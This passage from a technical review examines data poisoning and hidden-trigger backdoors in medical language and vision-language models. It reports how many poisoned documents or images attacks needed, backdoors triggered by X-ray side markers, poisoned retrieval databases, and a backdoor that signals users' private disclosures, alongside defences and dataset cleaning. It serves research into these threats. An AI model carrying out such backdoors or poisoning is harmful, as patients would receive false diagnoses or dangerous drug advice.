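Poisoned and clean models scored about the same on five medical benchmarks: MedQA, PubMedQA, MedMCQA and two medical sections of MMLU, a general exam. MedQA's 1,273 English test questions, for instance, cover all of medicine, so few would concern any given poisoned topic. The benchmarks are also multiple-choice, and a model can choose the right option but still write something false in its own text.

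Models this small usually score only modestly above guessing on medical exams, so their scores had little room to fall after poisoning. The study alone doesn't show that a more capable model would keep its scores. The fine-tuning experiments described below test this better.

The researchers also tried three ways of repairing a poisoned model. They told it to follow evidence-based medicine, gave it relevant abstracts from a collection of 23 million, and fine-tuned it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful output. However, they tested the first two on the model with 0.001 per cent poisoning, where the poisoning had added only about five percentage points of harmful output, so even a perfect remedy would have been hard to confirm. Models trained to follow instructions might also make better use of the prompt and the abstracts.

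### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed leaving the model as it is and screening its output. Their method uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form of concept, relationship, concept, such as "metformin, may treat, type 2 diabetes". They used a graph called BIOS, which its developers had compiled by software from PubMed papers and abstracts. After removing synonyms, it contained 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts. The check works as follows:

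1. GPT-4 reads the model's answer and rewrites each medical claim as a three-part statement.
2. A smaller language model, MedCPT, converts each part into a list of 768 numbers that reflects its meaning. Software then finds the concepts and relationship in the graph with the most similar numbers. This lets "lung cancer" match "lung carcinoma".
3. If the graph contains an exact match for a concept or relationship, the software discards the looser ones.
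4. The software looks for the matched statement in the graph. If it is there, the claim passes, and if not, the claim counts as false.
5. If the original claim contained a negation, the software reverses the verdict.

The last step is needed because the graph mostly records positive relationships. In the researchers' example, the claim "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" (a stroke caused by bleeding) matches the statement "aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke", which is not in the graph. Without the reversal, the software would reject this correct claim.

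The check caught 91.9 per cent of harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3 per cent of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). The F1 score, which combines the two, is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857.

Artsi and colleagues give the precision as 81.3 per cent, but that would make the F1 score 86.3 per cent. The 81.3 per cent figure is the check's recall on single statements. Recall is higher for whole passages, probably because a harmful passage often contains several false claims and the check needs to catch only one of them.

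The reported accuracy of 78.1 per cent makes the scores less impressive. Together, the three measures imply that about 715 of every 1,000 test passages were harmful. The check would have caught 657 of these but also flagged 161 of the 285 harmless passages, or 56 per cent. Flagging every passage would have given an F1 score of 83.4 per cent, only slightly below the reported 85.7.

The false alarms would be a serious problem in a hospital, where most answers are harmless. If 70 of every 1,000 answers were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the check would catch 64 of them and wrongly flag about 525 harmless ones, so only about one in nine flagged answers would be harmful.

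Looking up statements in the graph caused few errors. Accuracy was 99.4 per cent on statements taken directly from the graph, some of which the researchers had shuffled to make them false. It was 72.3 per cent on statements that GPT-4 had extracted from written passages. Extracting the statements by hand raised accuracy only to 77.8 per cent, which suggests that gaps in the graph and poor matches caused more errors than GPT-4 did. UMLS, another well-known medical database, did worse because it contained too few relationships between concepts. For example, it had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it.

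### What the graph leaves out

A three-part statement such as "methotrexate may treat rheumatoid arthritis" cannot include a dose. The statement is true, but patients normally take methotrexate once a week for this disease, and taking the same amount daily can kill them. An answer with the wrong schedule could therefore pass a check against such statements.

The graph also lacks clinical context. Doctors prescribe beta blockers for long-term heart failure but often avoid starting them when the condition suddenly worsens. A graph that records only "may treat" would not distinguish these uses, so both would pass the check. The researchers tried adding rules about incompatible relationships, such as one saying that a drug cannot both treat a condition and be unsuitable for it. That rule would be medically wrong for beta blockers and heart failure. The rules barely improved the scores, and the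 researchers dropped them because writing them by hand would become impractical for graphs with many relationships.

The check would make the opposite error with new findings, rejecting a correct claim about a treatment that appeared after the graph was built. According to TechSpot, PubMed also contains tests and treatments that doctors have since abandoned, and a check based on a graph of its papers could approve them. Errors like these, which nobody planted, need their own data-cleaning methods.

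For a multimodal model, the largest gap is that the graph doesn't cover the patient's image. Checking an answer against the graph can confirm that pneumonia may cause a cough, but the graph has no information about whether Ana Ruiz's X-ray shows pneumonia. The check also can't detect a missing warning, because it covers only the claims in an answer.

### Poisoning a fine-tuning set

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested poisoning on larger models that had already been trained. The researchers had GPT-4 summarise 1,200 de-identified discharge notes from MIMIC-III and write a normal and a harmful response to each of three tasks for every patient. The harmful responses advised against a COVID-19 vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen with warfarin, or ordered unnecessary scans. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000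 of the notes and tested them on the remaining 200.

The table shows how often some of the models made each recommendation, as a share of test patients. The first figure is for the model fine-tuned on normal responses, and the second is for the model fine-tuned on harmful ones.

| Model | COVID-19 vaccine | Dangerous drug pair | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 49.5% → 97.0% |
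| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 19.9% → 77.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 36.3% → 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 95.0% → 1.5% | 1.5% → 91.0% | 23.9% → 90.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B (medical) | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% | 23.9% → 84.6% |

The attack also worked on 200 patient summaries from published case reports, which differ in style from hospital notes. The harmful answers came with plausible reasons. Some prescribed ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease, and others suggested MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

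These models started with much more medical skill than those of Alber and colleagues, and they kept most of it. GPT-4o scored 80.8 per cent on MedQA after fine-tuning on normal drug advice and 80.2 per cent after fine-tuning on the dangerous version. The vaccine attack lowered the MedMCQA score from 73.6 to 69.9 per cent, a drop of nearly four times the standard error of the difference, which is unlikely to be chance. A developer with a clean version for comparison might notice the drop, but a hospital that received only the poisoned model would probably see a respectable exam score.

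The recommendations are also hard to interpret without a comparison. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine to every test patient, while Llama 2 70B recommended it to only 8 per cent. A low rate could therefore come from poisoning or from an unusually cautious model.

### Whether the weights reveal the poisoning

Yang and colleagues then compared the weights of three versions of Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned on sets with 0, 50 and 100 per cent harmful responses. They fine-tuned with a form of LoRA and calculated a measure based on the largest absolute value in the matrices it added. This measure tended to be higher in the versions trained on more harmful responses, probably because changing a model's usual advice requires bigger changes to its weights.

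The groups do differ in the size of their weights, but this difference is not yet a usable test for poisoning. A hospital with a single downloaded model has no clean copy to compare it with. Ordinary training choices, such as the learning rate or the number of epochs, also affect the size of the weights. The comparison used very heavy poisoning, and an attack with a few bad samples would presumably produce a smaller difference. Customers who use GPT-4o through an online service can't inspect its weights.

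Shrinking the largest weights reduced the attack's success rate on X-ray orders from 100 to 72 per cent, but it helped less with other tasks. Rewording the user's question worked better at first, reducing the success rate for GPT-4o by an average of 43 percentage points. When the researchers included reworded questions in the poisoned training data, the reduction fell to about 10 points for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama 3.3 70B.

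### A near-constant number of documents

Alber and colleagues measured poison as a share of the training text. If an attack's success depends on that share, an attacker needs more documents as training sets grow. Alber's team estimated that an attack on Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles but still cost less than $100.

Souly and colleagues, in a study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested another kind of attack and reached a different conclusion. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random tokens. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models,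 three for each of 24 combinations of settings.

The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 indicates noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Attacks with 100 documents failed. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

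The next table shows how different the two ways of counting are. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Tokens needed for a 0.001% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, smallest | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 120,000 |
| Alber and colleagues, larger model | 104.7 billion | 0.0004% | 1.05 million |
| Souly and colleagues, largest | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 2.6 million |
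| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion | 0.00002% | 20 million |

For a model the size of Llama 2 70B, an attacker who needed to poison a fixed share of the training data would have to plant almost 50 times as much text as one who needed 250 documents.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except those containing a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the number of poisoned samples needed. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5.

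Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that attacks became stronger as the poisoned share rose. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75 per cent of the samples were poisoned. They kept the size of the set fixed, so the effect could have come from either the share or the number of poisoned samples. Seventy-five per cent of 1,000 samples is 750, far more than an attacker could easily add without a developer noticing. The attack is more realistic for someone who fine-tunes a model and then distributes it.

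### Gibberish and believable falsehoods

The 250-document result may not apply to medicine because its backdoor produced gibberish, which a doctor would notice at once, whereas a false drug warning could go unnoticed for months. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier researchers found it harder to bypass safety training than to produce gibberish.

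The objection is only partly right, because the near-constant number of poisoned samples is not limited to attacks that produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and their fine-tuned models answered harmful requests coherently. The number of poisoned samples mattered most in those cases too.

The trigger may be a more important difference. In the formula p = f / (f + t), t is the amount of true text that competes with the false text. A rare trigger phrase appears only in the attacker's documents, so t stays at zero however much clean text is added. A false claim about vaccines competes with all the true text about vaccines in the training data, and a larger web crawl contains more of that text. This would explain why a fixed number of poisoned documents could be enough for a backdoor, while a general false claim might require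 a fixed share of the text on its topic.

These studies did not test that explanation. Souly and colleagues suggest another factor: larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution for any kind of poison. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) also found larger models more vulnerable, although Yang and colleagues saw similar results for the 7-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 2. To settle the question, researchers would need to plant a fixed number of false medical articles, without a trigger, in training sets of increasing size. Alber and colleagues did not do this, so their result could depend on either the number of false articles (2,000) or their share of the training data (0.001 per cent).

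The figure of 250 is therefore a poor estimate of how many fake articles it would take to make a model recommend a dangerous drug to everyone. It is a better estimate for a medical backdoor, such as bad advice that appears only when a note contains a certain phrase. Anthropic argues that getting documents into the training set is harder than writing them, since an attacker with one guaranteed web page could make it longer. Developers may also filter out low-quality pages and remove duplicates.

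A planted behaviour must also survive later training. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. They did not give their pretrained models the instruction and safety training that a commercial model receives, and they describe earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive it as inconclusive. Goh and colleagues are more pessimistic, citing Anthropic research in which backdoors persisted through three common kinds of safety training.

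Adding images to a language model may do little to remove false claims it has already learned. LLaVA-Med's first medical training stage left the language model unchanged, so any false claim in it would have remained. The second stage did update the language model, but with conversations about only 60,000 images. In that set, 250 poisoned conversations would make up about 0.4 per cent of the data, and an attacker could put the trigger in the image instead of the text.

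## Hidden triggers planted in medical images and image-text pairs

A small mark on an X-ray could act as a backdoor's trigger, making a multimodal model write a false report while it still writes normal reports for unmarked X-rays. In experiments, such backdoors have often worked more than 90% of the time with little effect on the models' scores on unmarked images. Defences tried on medical images have weakened these backdoors but seldom removed them.

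### How a mark becomes a trigger

Suppose 200 chest X-rays in a training set carry the same small mark and come with false reports of a collapsed lung. The lungs look normal, and thousands of other normal lungs in the set have normal reports, so the model can predict the false reports from the mark but not from the anatomy. Training lowers the loss by strengthening the link between the mark and the false reports, and the model's reading of unmarked X-rays hardly changes.

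A mark that appears only in poisoned samples, like a rare trigger phrase in text, is never paired with true reports. If the mark is common in hospital images, it also appears with true reports, which should weaken its link to the false ones.

### Normal images and normal reports, wrongly matched

An attacker can also poison image-text training data by pairing images with the wrong reports. For example, a genuine X-ray from one patient could be paired with a well-written pneumonia report from another. Checking only the images or only the reports would not reveal the mismatch. Accidental mismatches also occur, but they don't consistently link the same mark in an image to the same diagnosis.

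The training method of MedCLIP, a model that scores how well a chest X-ray matches a text, makes each wrong match more harmful. Because genuine pairs are scarce, the method matches an image with any report that has similar diagnostic labels. The strength of the match between image i and report j is

sᵢⱼ = (aᵢ · bⱼ) / (|aᵢ| |bⱼ|),

where aᵢ and bⱼ are their lists of labels. With two labels, "pneumonia" and "normal", an X-ray labelled (1, 0) has a match of 1 with every pneumonia report and 0 with every normal report. If someone changes the label to (0, 1), all of those values swap. One false label can therefore pull an image towards every normal report in the batch.

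Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, used this weakness to plant backdoors in MedCLIP. With wrong matches in 0.05 per cent of the data, the attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time. However, the attacker also had to tamper with the training procedure, so this result applies to someone who alters a public model and uploads it again. Someone who could only contribute data would probably need more poisoned samples.

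### An ordinary X-ray marker as the trigger

Radiographers often place a small "L" on an X-ray to show the patient's left side. In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) used such a marker as a trigger. They trained a general multimodal model on 2,000 chest X-rays with descriptions written by GPT-4. The backdoored model was meant to describe a marked X-ray as it normally would, then recommend a fictitious medicine.

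The researchers evaluated the attack on 50 images. The model recommended the medicine for 98 per cent of the triggered images and 2 per cent (one image) of the clean ones. The original model never recommended it. With so few images, the true rate of false activation could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 11 per cent. Even at 2 per cent, a hospital that processed 1,000 X-rays a week would see about 20 false activations a week, which staff would probably notice.

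In this experiment too, the attacker controlled the training, including that of the image encoder, which many developers leave unchanged when they adapt a model. In a separate test on everyday photographs, Yuan and colleagues made a model write "cat" instead of "dog" when the image contained a trigger. The attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time when they also trained the encoder and 26 per cent of the time when they did not.

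### How much poisoned data a visual trigger needs

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) is a better guide to what an attacker could do by adding data alone. It uses everyday images to compare 12 attacks on two general models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 20,000 clean samples plus poisoned ones, usually without changing the image encoder. When about 1 per cent of the data was poisoned, text triggers worked almost every time for four of the five behaviours tested.

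Small image patches mostly failed at that level but worked much better at 5 per cent. The table shows how often a patch produced each behaviour in LLaVA-1.5.

| Behaviour | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Adding a planted sentence | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| Obeying a harmful request | 32.3% | 97.1% |
| Naming the wrong object | 17.1% | 64.8% |
| Describing a different image | 0.6% | 59.5% |

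Of these behaviours, naming the wrong object is probably the closest to a misdiagnosis, and it was among the harder ones to plant. A pattern blended into the whole image was more effective than a patch. At 1 per cent poisoning, it succeeded 70 to 97 per cent of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 30 to 72 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL.

The backdoored models kept most of their ordinary skill. LLaVA-1.5 scored 76.7 on questions about images before fine-tuning and about 75 afterwards. The fine-tuning itself may have caused this drop, because the researchers compared the backdoored model with the original and not with one fine-tuned only on clean data. The patch also worked with LoRA, which a hospital might choose because it needs less computing power than full fine-tuning. At 5 per cent poisoning, with LoRA applied to the language model and connecting layer, the patch's success rates ranged from 82 to 100 per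 cent.

In these experiments, a poisoning rate of 1 per cent meant roughly 200 poisoned samples, and 5 per cent meant roughly 1,000. Since the clean set stayed the same size, the results do not show whether the number of poisoned samples or their share mattered more. An attacker might reach these rates more easily in medicine, where image collections are often small. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* points out that 250 poisoned samples would make up 2.5 per cent of a set of 10,000 images.

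### Backdoors in medical image-text models

*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of hidden triggers in medical images. It covers MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP on chest X-rays, and PLIP and QuiltNet on microscope images of tissue. These models diagnose by choosing the text description that best matches the image, rather than by writing a report.

A hospital can adapt such a model without changing its weights by training a prompt, a short list of numbers that goes before the name of each diagnosis. This needs very little data. Khan and colleagues used 32 images per diagnosis and poisoned 5 per cent of them, so a task with two diagnoses would have about three poisoned images out of 64. In their scenario, the attacker trains the prompt and supplies it to the hospital or posts it online.

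The trigger combined a small patch with a faint pattern across the image. It produced the attacker's chosen diagnosis in 82 to 100 per cent of cases across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy on clean images usually stayed close to its level with an unpoisoned prompt. The main exception was MedCLIP on MIMIC chest X-rays, where accuracy fell from 58.5 to 47.2 per cent.

Using the prompt with a different model did not reliably disable the backdoor. The success rate of prompts and triggers made for MedCLIP fell by less than 10 percentage points on BiomedCLIP, but those made for BiomedCLIP were much less effective on MedCLIP.

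### Harmless marks that look like triggers

Many harmless features of medical images resemble triggers. A pacemaker appears as a bright shape with sharp edges, and scanners add letters, borders and scale bars. Jin and colleagues found trigger-like patches in unaltered endoscopy images and chest X-rays. A detector that flags every unusual patch would therefore raise many false alarms.

These features can also set off a backdoor by accident. *StealthMark* (2026) measured this in models that outline structures in medical images, using backdoors meant to prove who owned a model. When the trigger resembled a natural black edge, more than 40 per cent of clean images activated it. Fewer than one in 10,000 clean images activated text and patch triggers in SAM, one of the three models tested, but the other two remained prone to false activation. Frequent accidents would make a backdoor easier to discover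 in routine testing and could harm patients whose images no attacker had touched.

### Scanning the model and its training data

Some scanners try to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible answer, they search for a small change that would make the model give that answer whatever the image shows. If one answer is unusually easy to force, the model may have a backdoor. This method suits a classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses better than a multimodal model, which can write any sentence. In their study of MedCLIP, Jin and colleagues concluded that existing defences were insufficient to detect such backdoors.

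*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes two scanners for text models. One tries many candidate trigger words and looks for abnormal output scores. The other examines the model's attention, the weights it gives to different words, because a trigger word tends to draw attention away from the rest of the sentence. An image scanner can't test a list of candidates this way because an image trigger could have any shape, position or texture.

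A defender with the training data can instead look for poisoned samples that form a group inside the model. The model converts each image into a list of numbers, h. Images that share a label and a trigger may have similar lists, which differ from those of clean images with the same label. One method, called spectral signatures, finds the direction v in which the lists vary most and gives each image the score

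score = ((h − h̄) · v)²,

where h̄ is the average list for that label. The images with the highest scores are the most suspicious. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines this score with a program that sorts the lists into clusters.

The medical test in that paper used chest X-rays reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. Side markers and pacemaker wires would barely be visible at that size, so the test is a poor guide to performance on full-size clinical images. The method also needs the full training set, which a hospital that downloads a finished model will rarely have.

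Clustering may miss some backdoors. When Khan and colleagues plotted the image features, the triggered images did not form a single cluster, perhaps because part of the backdoor was in the text prompt. They drew this conclusion from the plots and did not test a clustering defence.

### Disturbing the image or repairing the prompt

A hospital could also alter every image slightly before the model sees it, to try to damage any trigger. Khan and colleagues tested four of these alterations on their medical images. They also tested a repair that trains a new prompt on a small set of clean, labelled images while pushing it away from the suspect prompt. The table gives the averages over their 12 combinations of model and dataset.

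| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 75% |
| Blurring | 72% | 74% |
| JPEG compression | 66% | 69% |
| Feature squeezing (removing fine detail) | 81% | 74% |
| Pixel deflection (swapping nearby pixels) | 64% | 47% |
| New prompt | 40% | 77% |

The new prompt was the best defence on average, but its results varied widely. The attack still succeeded 5 per cent of the time against MedCLIP on one set of X-rays and 67 per cent of the time against QuiltNet on one set of tissue images. The new prompt was trained only on clean images, so it should not contain the planted link. The trigger probably still had some effect because the attacker had tuned its pattern to the image encoder, which the repair does not change. Some of the remaining "successes" may also be ordinary mistakes, since BiomedCLIP diagnosed only 35 per cent of the MIMIC X-rays correctly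 even with an unpoisoned prompt.

For a trigger like the "L" marker, covering all writing on the image might work better than blurring it, though it would also hide the side label.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

Further training on clean samples can weaken the link between a trigger and its effect. Yuan and colleagues tested this on their backdoored models, using only everyday images. Fine-tuning on 500 clean samples removed a backdoor that added a sentence to the description. A backdoor that replaced one word with another still worked 98 per cent of the time after the same fine-tuning, and 87 per cent after fine-tuning on 2,000 samples.

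Fine-tuning on the larger clean set also made the model swap the same words on 30 per cent of images without a trigger, up from 1 per cent. The model had partly lost the link to the trigger but kept the false association between the words. In a medical model, a similar change could turn a hidden error, such as writing "right" for "left", into a common one in ordinary reports.

The X-ray backdoor added a sentence, so fine-tuning might remove it too, but the researchers did not test this. They also tried blurring everyday images and restoring them with an image generator. This reduced the average success rate of word swaps from 93 to 50 per cent and of added sentences from 84 to 52 per cent. A small patch used to trigger an added sentence still worked every time.

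### False cases in a retrieval database

An attacker can also mislead a model without altering its training. Some medical assistants search a database for images similar to the patient's and give the model those images' reports. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Peiru Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added false image-report pairs to such databases. These pairs made up less than 1 per cent of the entries. The images were altered imperceptibly so that searches would find them more often, and the reports contained believable errors, such as a milder description of a serious finding.

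Across five models, including GPT-5 and LLaVA-Med, average performance on medical tasks fell by 8.78 per cent. The average drop is modest because many searches did not return a false entry, but the effect could be severe when one did. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect, GPT-5 scored 92 at classifying bowel tissue with a clean database. It scored 0 on the images for which the search returned a false entry. Three filters that checked for unusual images, unusual text or poor matches between them barely reduced how often searches returned false entries. Once someone finds a false entry, though, deleting it is much easier than removing a backdoor from a model's weights.

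### Models that signal private disclosures

A backdoor can also leak what users tell a model. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisoned Conversation*, tampered with two general models that can chat and generate images. If a user mentioned depression or a pregnancy, for example, the model added an invisible signal to images it generated later in the same chat. If the user then posted one of those images online, anyone with the matching detector could read the signal, even when the model ran only on the user's own computer.

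The researchers tested 13 kinds of disclosure. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, their detector caught an average of 70 per cent of the images that followed a disclosure. In the main tests of one model, OmniGen2, it caught every image that followed a disclosure of depression. If 50 of 1,000 posted images followed a disclosure, a detector with average performance would correctly flag 35 and wrongly flag about 10. General image-forensics tests, which a user might run without knowing the signal, had AUCs between 0.46 and 0.79.

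The signal reveals only whether the user mentioned a subject that the attacker had chosen in advance. The experiments did not include medical models, and Braun and colleagues expect text to offer less room for a hidden signal than images do. They advise users to discuss sensitive subjects in a separate chat from the one where they generate images, so that the model has no disclosure to encode in an image.

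## Finding wrong labels, mismatched pairs and outdated facts before training

Accidental errors are common in medical training data, and software can catch some of them before training. It is good at finding duplicate photographs and can look up retracted papers. But tools for finding wrong diagnoses have done little better than guessing when researchers tested them on real errors.

### Labels that software takes from reports

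Most large X-ray collections get their diagnostic labels from programs that read the radiologists' reports. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) describes one of these programs, the CheXpert labeller, which marks each condition as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the report does not mention it.

Many images can show a disease that their labels leave blank. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, compared the labels that software had extracted from the reports of 2,160 MIMIC-CXR studies with radiologists' readings of the images. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 1,080 studies, but the software had labelled only 14 of those as positive. The reports ruled out an enlarged heart in 55 of the 1,066 misses and did not mention one in the other 1,011. The software had mostly read the reports correctly, but the reports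 were incomplete. A multimodal model trained on the same reports would learn to leave out enlarged hearts.

The miss rate is probably lower in the whole archive, because the sample excluded portable X-rays and patients who went to intensive care. Agreement also varied by condition, with a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) of 0.01 for enlarged hearts and 0.32 for fluid around the lungs.

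A finding can be positive on an X-ray but negative in its report, or the reverse. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two radiologists label 650 X-rays without seeing the reports, and the reports without seeing the X-rays. Of the 794 findings that were positive on the image, 59 per cent were negative in the report. Of the 618 that were positive in the report, 40 per cent were negative on the image.

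Many of these differences are not mistakes. The radiologist who wrote the report knew the patient's history, which can help distinguish infection from fluid. The two radiologists who saw only the images also disagreed, with a kappa of 0.15 for partly collapsed lung tissue. Labels from the "Findings" and "Impression" sections of the same MIMIC-CXR report often differed too (an average kappa of 0.31 over four conditions). A developer therefore has to decide whether a label should describe the image or the doctor's conclusion before looking for wrong labels.

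### True statements that lose their context

Reports often refer to earlier scans that the model never sees, as Ana Ruiz's did with "unchanged since March". About 76 per cent of MIMIC-CXR reports contain a word such as "unchanged" or "prior", according to *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022). Keyword searches somewhat overcount these references. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024), a similar search found 0.76 references to earlier scans per generated report, while radiologists counted 0.63.

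Models trained on radiologists' reports readily learn to compare a scan with earlier ones. *MAIRA-2* (2024) describes a report-writing model that, when trained without the earlier scans, made comparisons in close to 75 per cent of its reports, about as often as the radiologists did. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), deleting the comparison sentences from the training reports reduced invented comparisons by 99.8 per cent but also lowered the model's clinical score by 4.0 per cent. The deleted sentences presumably contained real findings too, as "small effusion, unchanged" does. Rewriting them to remove only the comparison might preserve more of those findings.

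Captions from journal articles have a similar problem. In *MedPMC*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined BIOMEDICA, a collection of 24 million image-text pairs from PubMed Central. In a sample of its single-panel images, 80.3 per cent were not medical, and many were graphs. Multi-panel figures made up 61 per cent of the collection, and each was paired with its full caption. If panel A shows a healthy lung and panel B a tumour, a model trained on the pair can't match the words to the correct panel.

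Dividing the captions introduces errors of its own. The software used to build PMC-OA, an older collection, had an F1 score of 48.5 per cent at splitting captions and matching the pieces to panels. GPT-4 Turbo scored 75.2, and the model that Kim and colleagues trained for the task scored 81.4. In an eye-image collection built in a similar way, the usual mistakes were leaving panel letters in the text, dropping phrases that applied to every panel, and slightly rewording the text. *Scientific Domain Knowledge Improves Vision-Language Fundus Models* (2026) describes their effect as minor. In *FigEx2* (2026), Song, Das and colleagues found no caption for 16.3 per cent of 346,567 multi-panel figures.

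The cleaning seems to be worth the effort. Kim and colleagues trained an image-text model on their 11 million cleaned pairs, using the same design and settings as an earlier model trained on BIOMEDICA. The new model's average AUC over 26 medical tests was 7.1 percentage points higher. When they used it as the image encoder in LLaVA-Med, accuracy rose by 16.9 points on one set of medical questions and by 1.9 points on another, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The comparison does not separate the benefit of better captions from that of removing millions of graphs.

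### Retracted papers, old guidelines and generated text

In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) estimated that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. The collection included 48 per cent of the retracted health and biology papers Gracia searched for. For 79 per cent of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A retracted paper is not necessarily false, however. The retraction notice cited errors or unreliable results in 27 per cent of cases, and duplicate publication in 10 per cent.

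Superseded guidelines are harder to count, because a new guideline rarely lists the old sentences it replaces. Such lists do exist for European Union law. Gracia checked 2,082 official corrections to legal texts and found that a legal training set still had the uncorrected wording for 95.5 per cent of them. The rate for medical guidelines may be higher or lower, but a collector who downloads a document only once will miss later changes in either field.

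Errors in model-written text depend on the task. For *MedHEval* (2025), GPT-4 removed patient history from 500 X-ray reports, and 490 remained after human review, which suggests that reviewers rejected about 2 per cent. A model has more room for error when it writes new text. When GPT-4 wrote text for LLaVA-Med, for example, it added possible causes that were not in the source caption. Nazar, Nazar and colleagues (2025), in *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, recommend recording which model wrote each sample. The developer can then find everything a model wrote if it later turns out to make a particular mistake.

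### Records of origin and version

The simplest cleaning method is to record each sample's source and check that source again before training. *Advancing Medical Representation Learning Through High-Quality Data* (2025) describes a dataset of 2.2 million image-text pairs that includes each source article's PubMed ID. PubMed marks retracted articles in its publication-type field, which *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025) used to build a test set. A short program could use the IDs to list every pair from a retracted article.

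Asking a language model whether a paper has been retracted is unreliable. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers. The models described 82 to 88 per cent of the papers as not retracted, depending on the model.

Dates can also help a model choose between versions. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 legal passages, and they chose the correction 53 per cent of the time, close to chance. When the date and the word "corrigendum" were attached, the four larger models chose the correction at least 99 per cent of the time. The labels were in the prompt, so the result does not show what effect they would have in training data.

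Records of origin don't help when an error has spread to other sites. Gracia found 124 corrected legal errors on the web, 113 of them on sites other than the EU's. Similarly, a health blog that repeats a retracted claim without citing the paper would pass a retraction check.

### Duplicate detection

Duplicates give an error extra weight in training and make private details easier to memorise. They can also expose errors, since two different diagnoses for the same photograph can't both be right. Perceptual hashing finds duplicates by reducing each image to a short fingerprint and comparing the fingerprints. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfClean, which trains a network on the images without using their labels. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and SelfClean ranks pairs of images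 by the distance between their embeddings.

The best medical test of such tools is *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025), from the same group. It collected 496,377 judgements from 933 medical crowd workers on the 16,577 skin photographs in Fitzpatrick 17k. The last column of the table shows how many of the 100 items each tool ranked most suspicious were real problems.

| Problem | Share of images | Tool | AUC | Correct in top 100 |
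|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | 21% | Perceptual hashing | about 0.50 | – |
| | | SelfClean | 0.92 | 100 |
| Off-topic images | 4% | Standard outlier detectors | 0.76–0.77 | fewer than 52 |
| | | SelfClean | 0.67 | 52 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 32% | Confident learning | 0.48 | 35 or fewer |
| | | SelfClean | 0.58 | 35 or fewer |

SelfClean detects near-duplicates very well, but X-rays are harder because they look alike. When the researchers planted altered copies in a set of X-rays, SelfClean had an AUC of 0.985 but an average precision of only 0.4 per cent. Average precision falls when false alarms rank above real copies. A set of 10,000 images contains about 50 million pairs, so even a tiny share of false alarms can outnumber the real copies. The X-ray set may also have contained genuine duplicates that were counted as false alarms.

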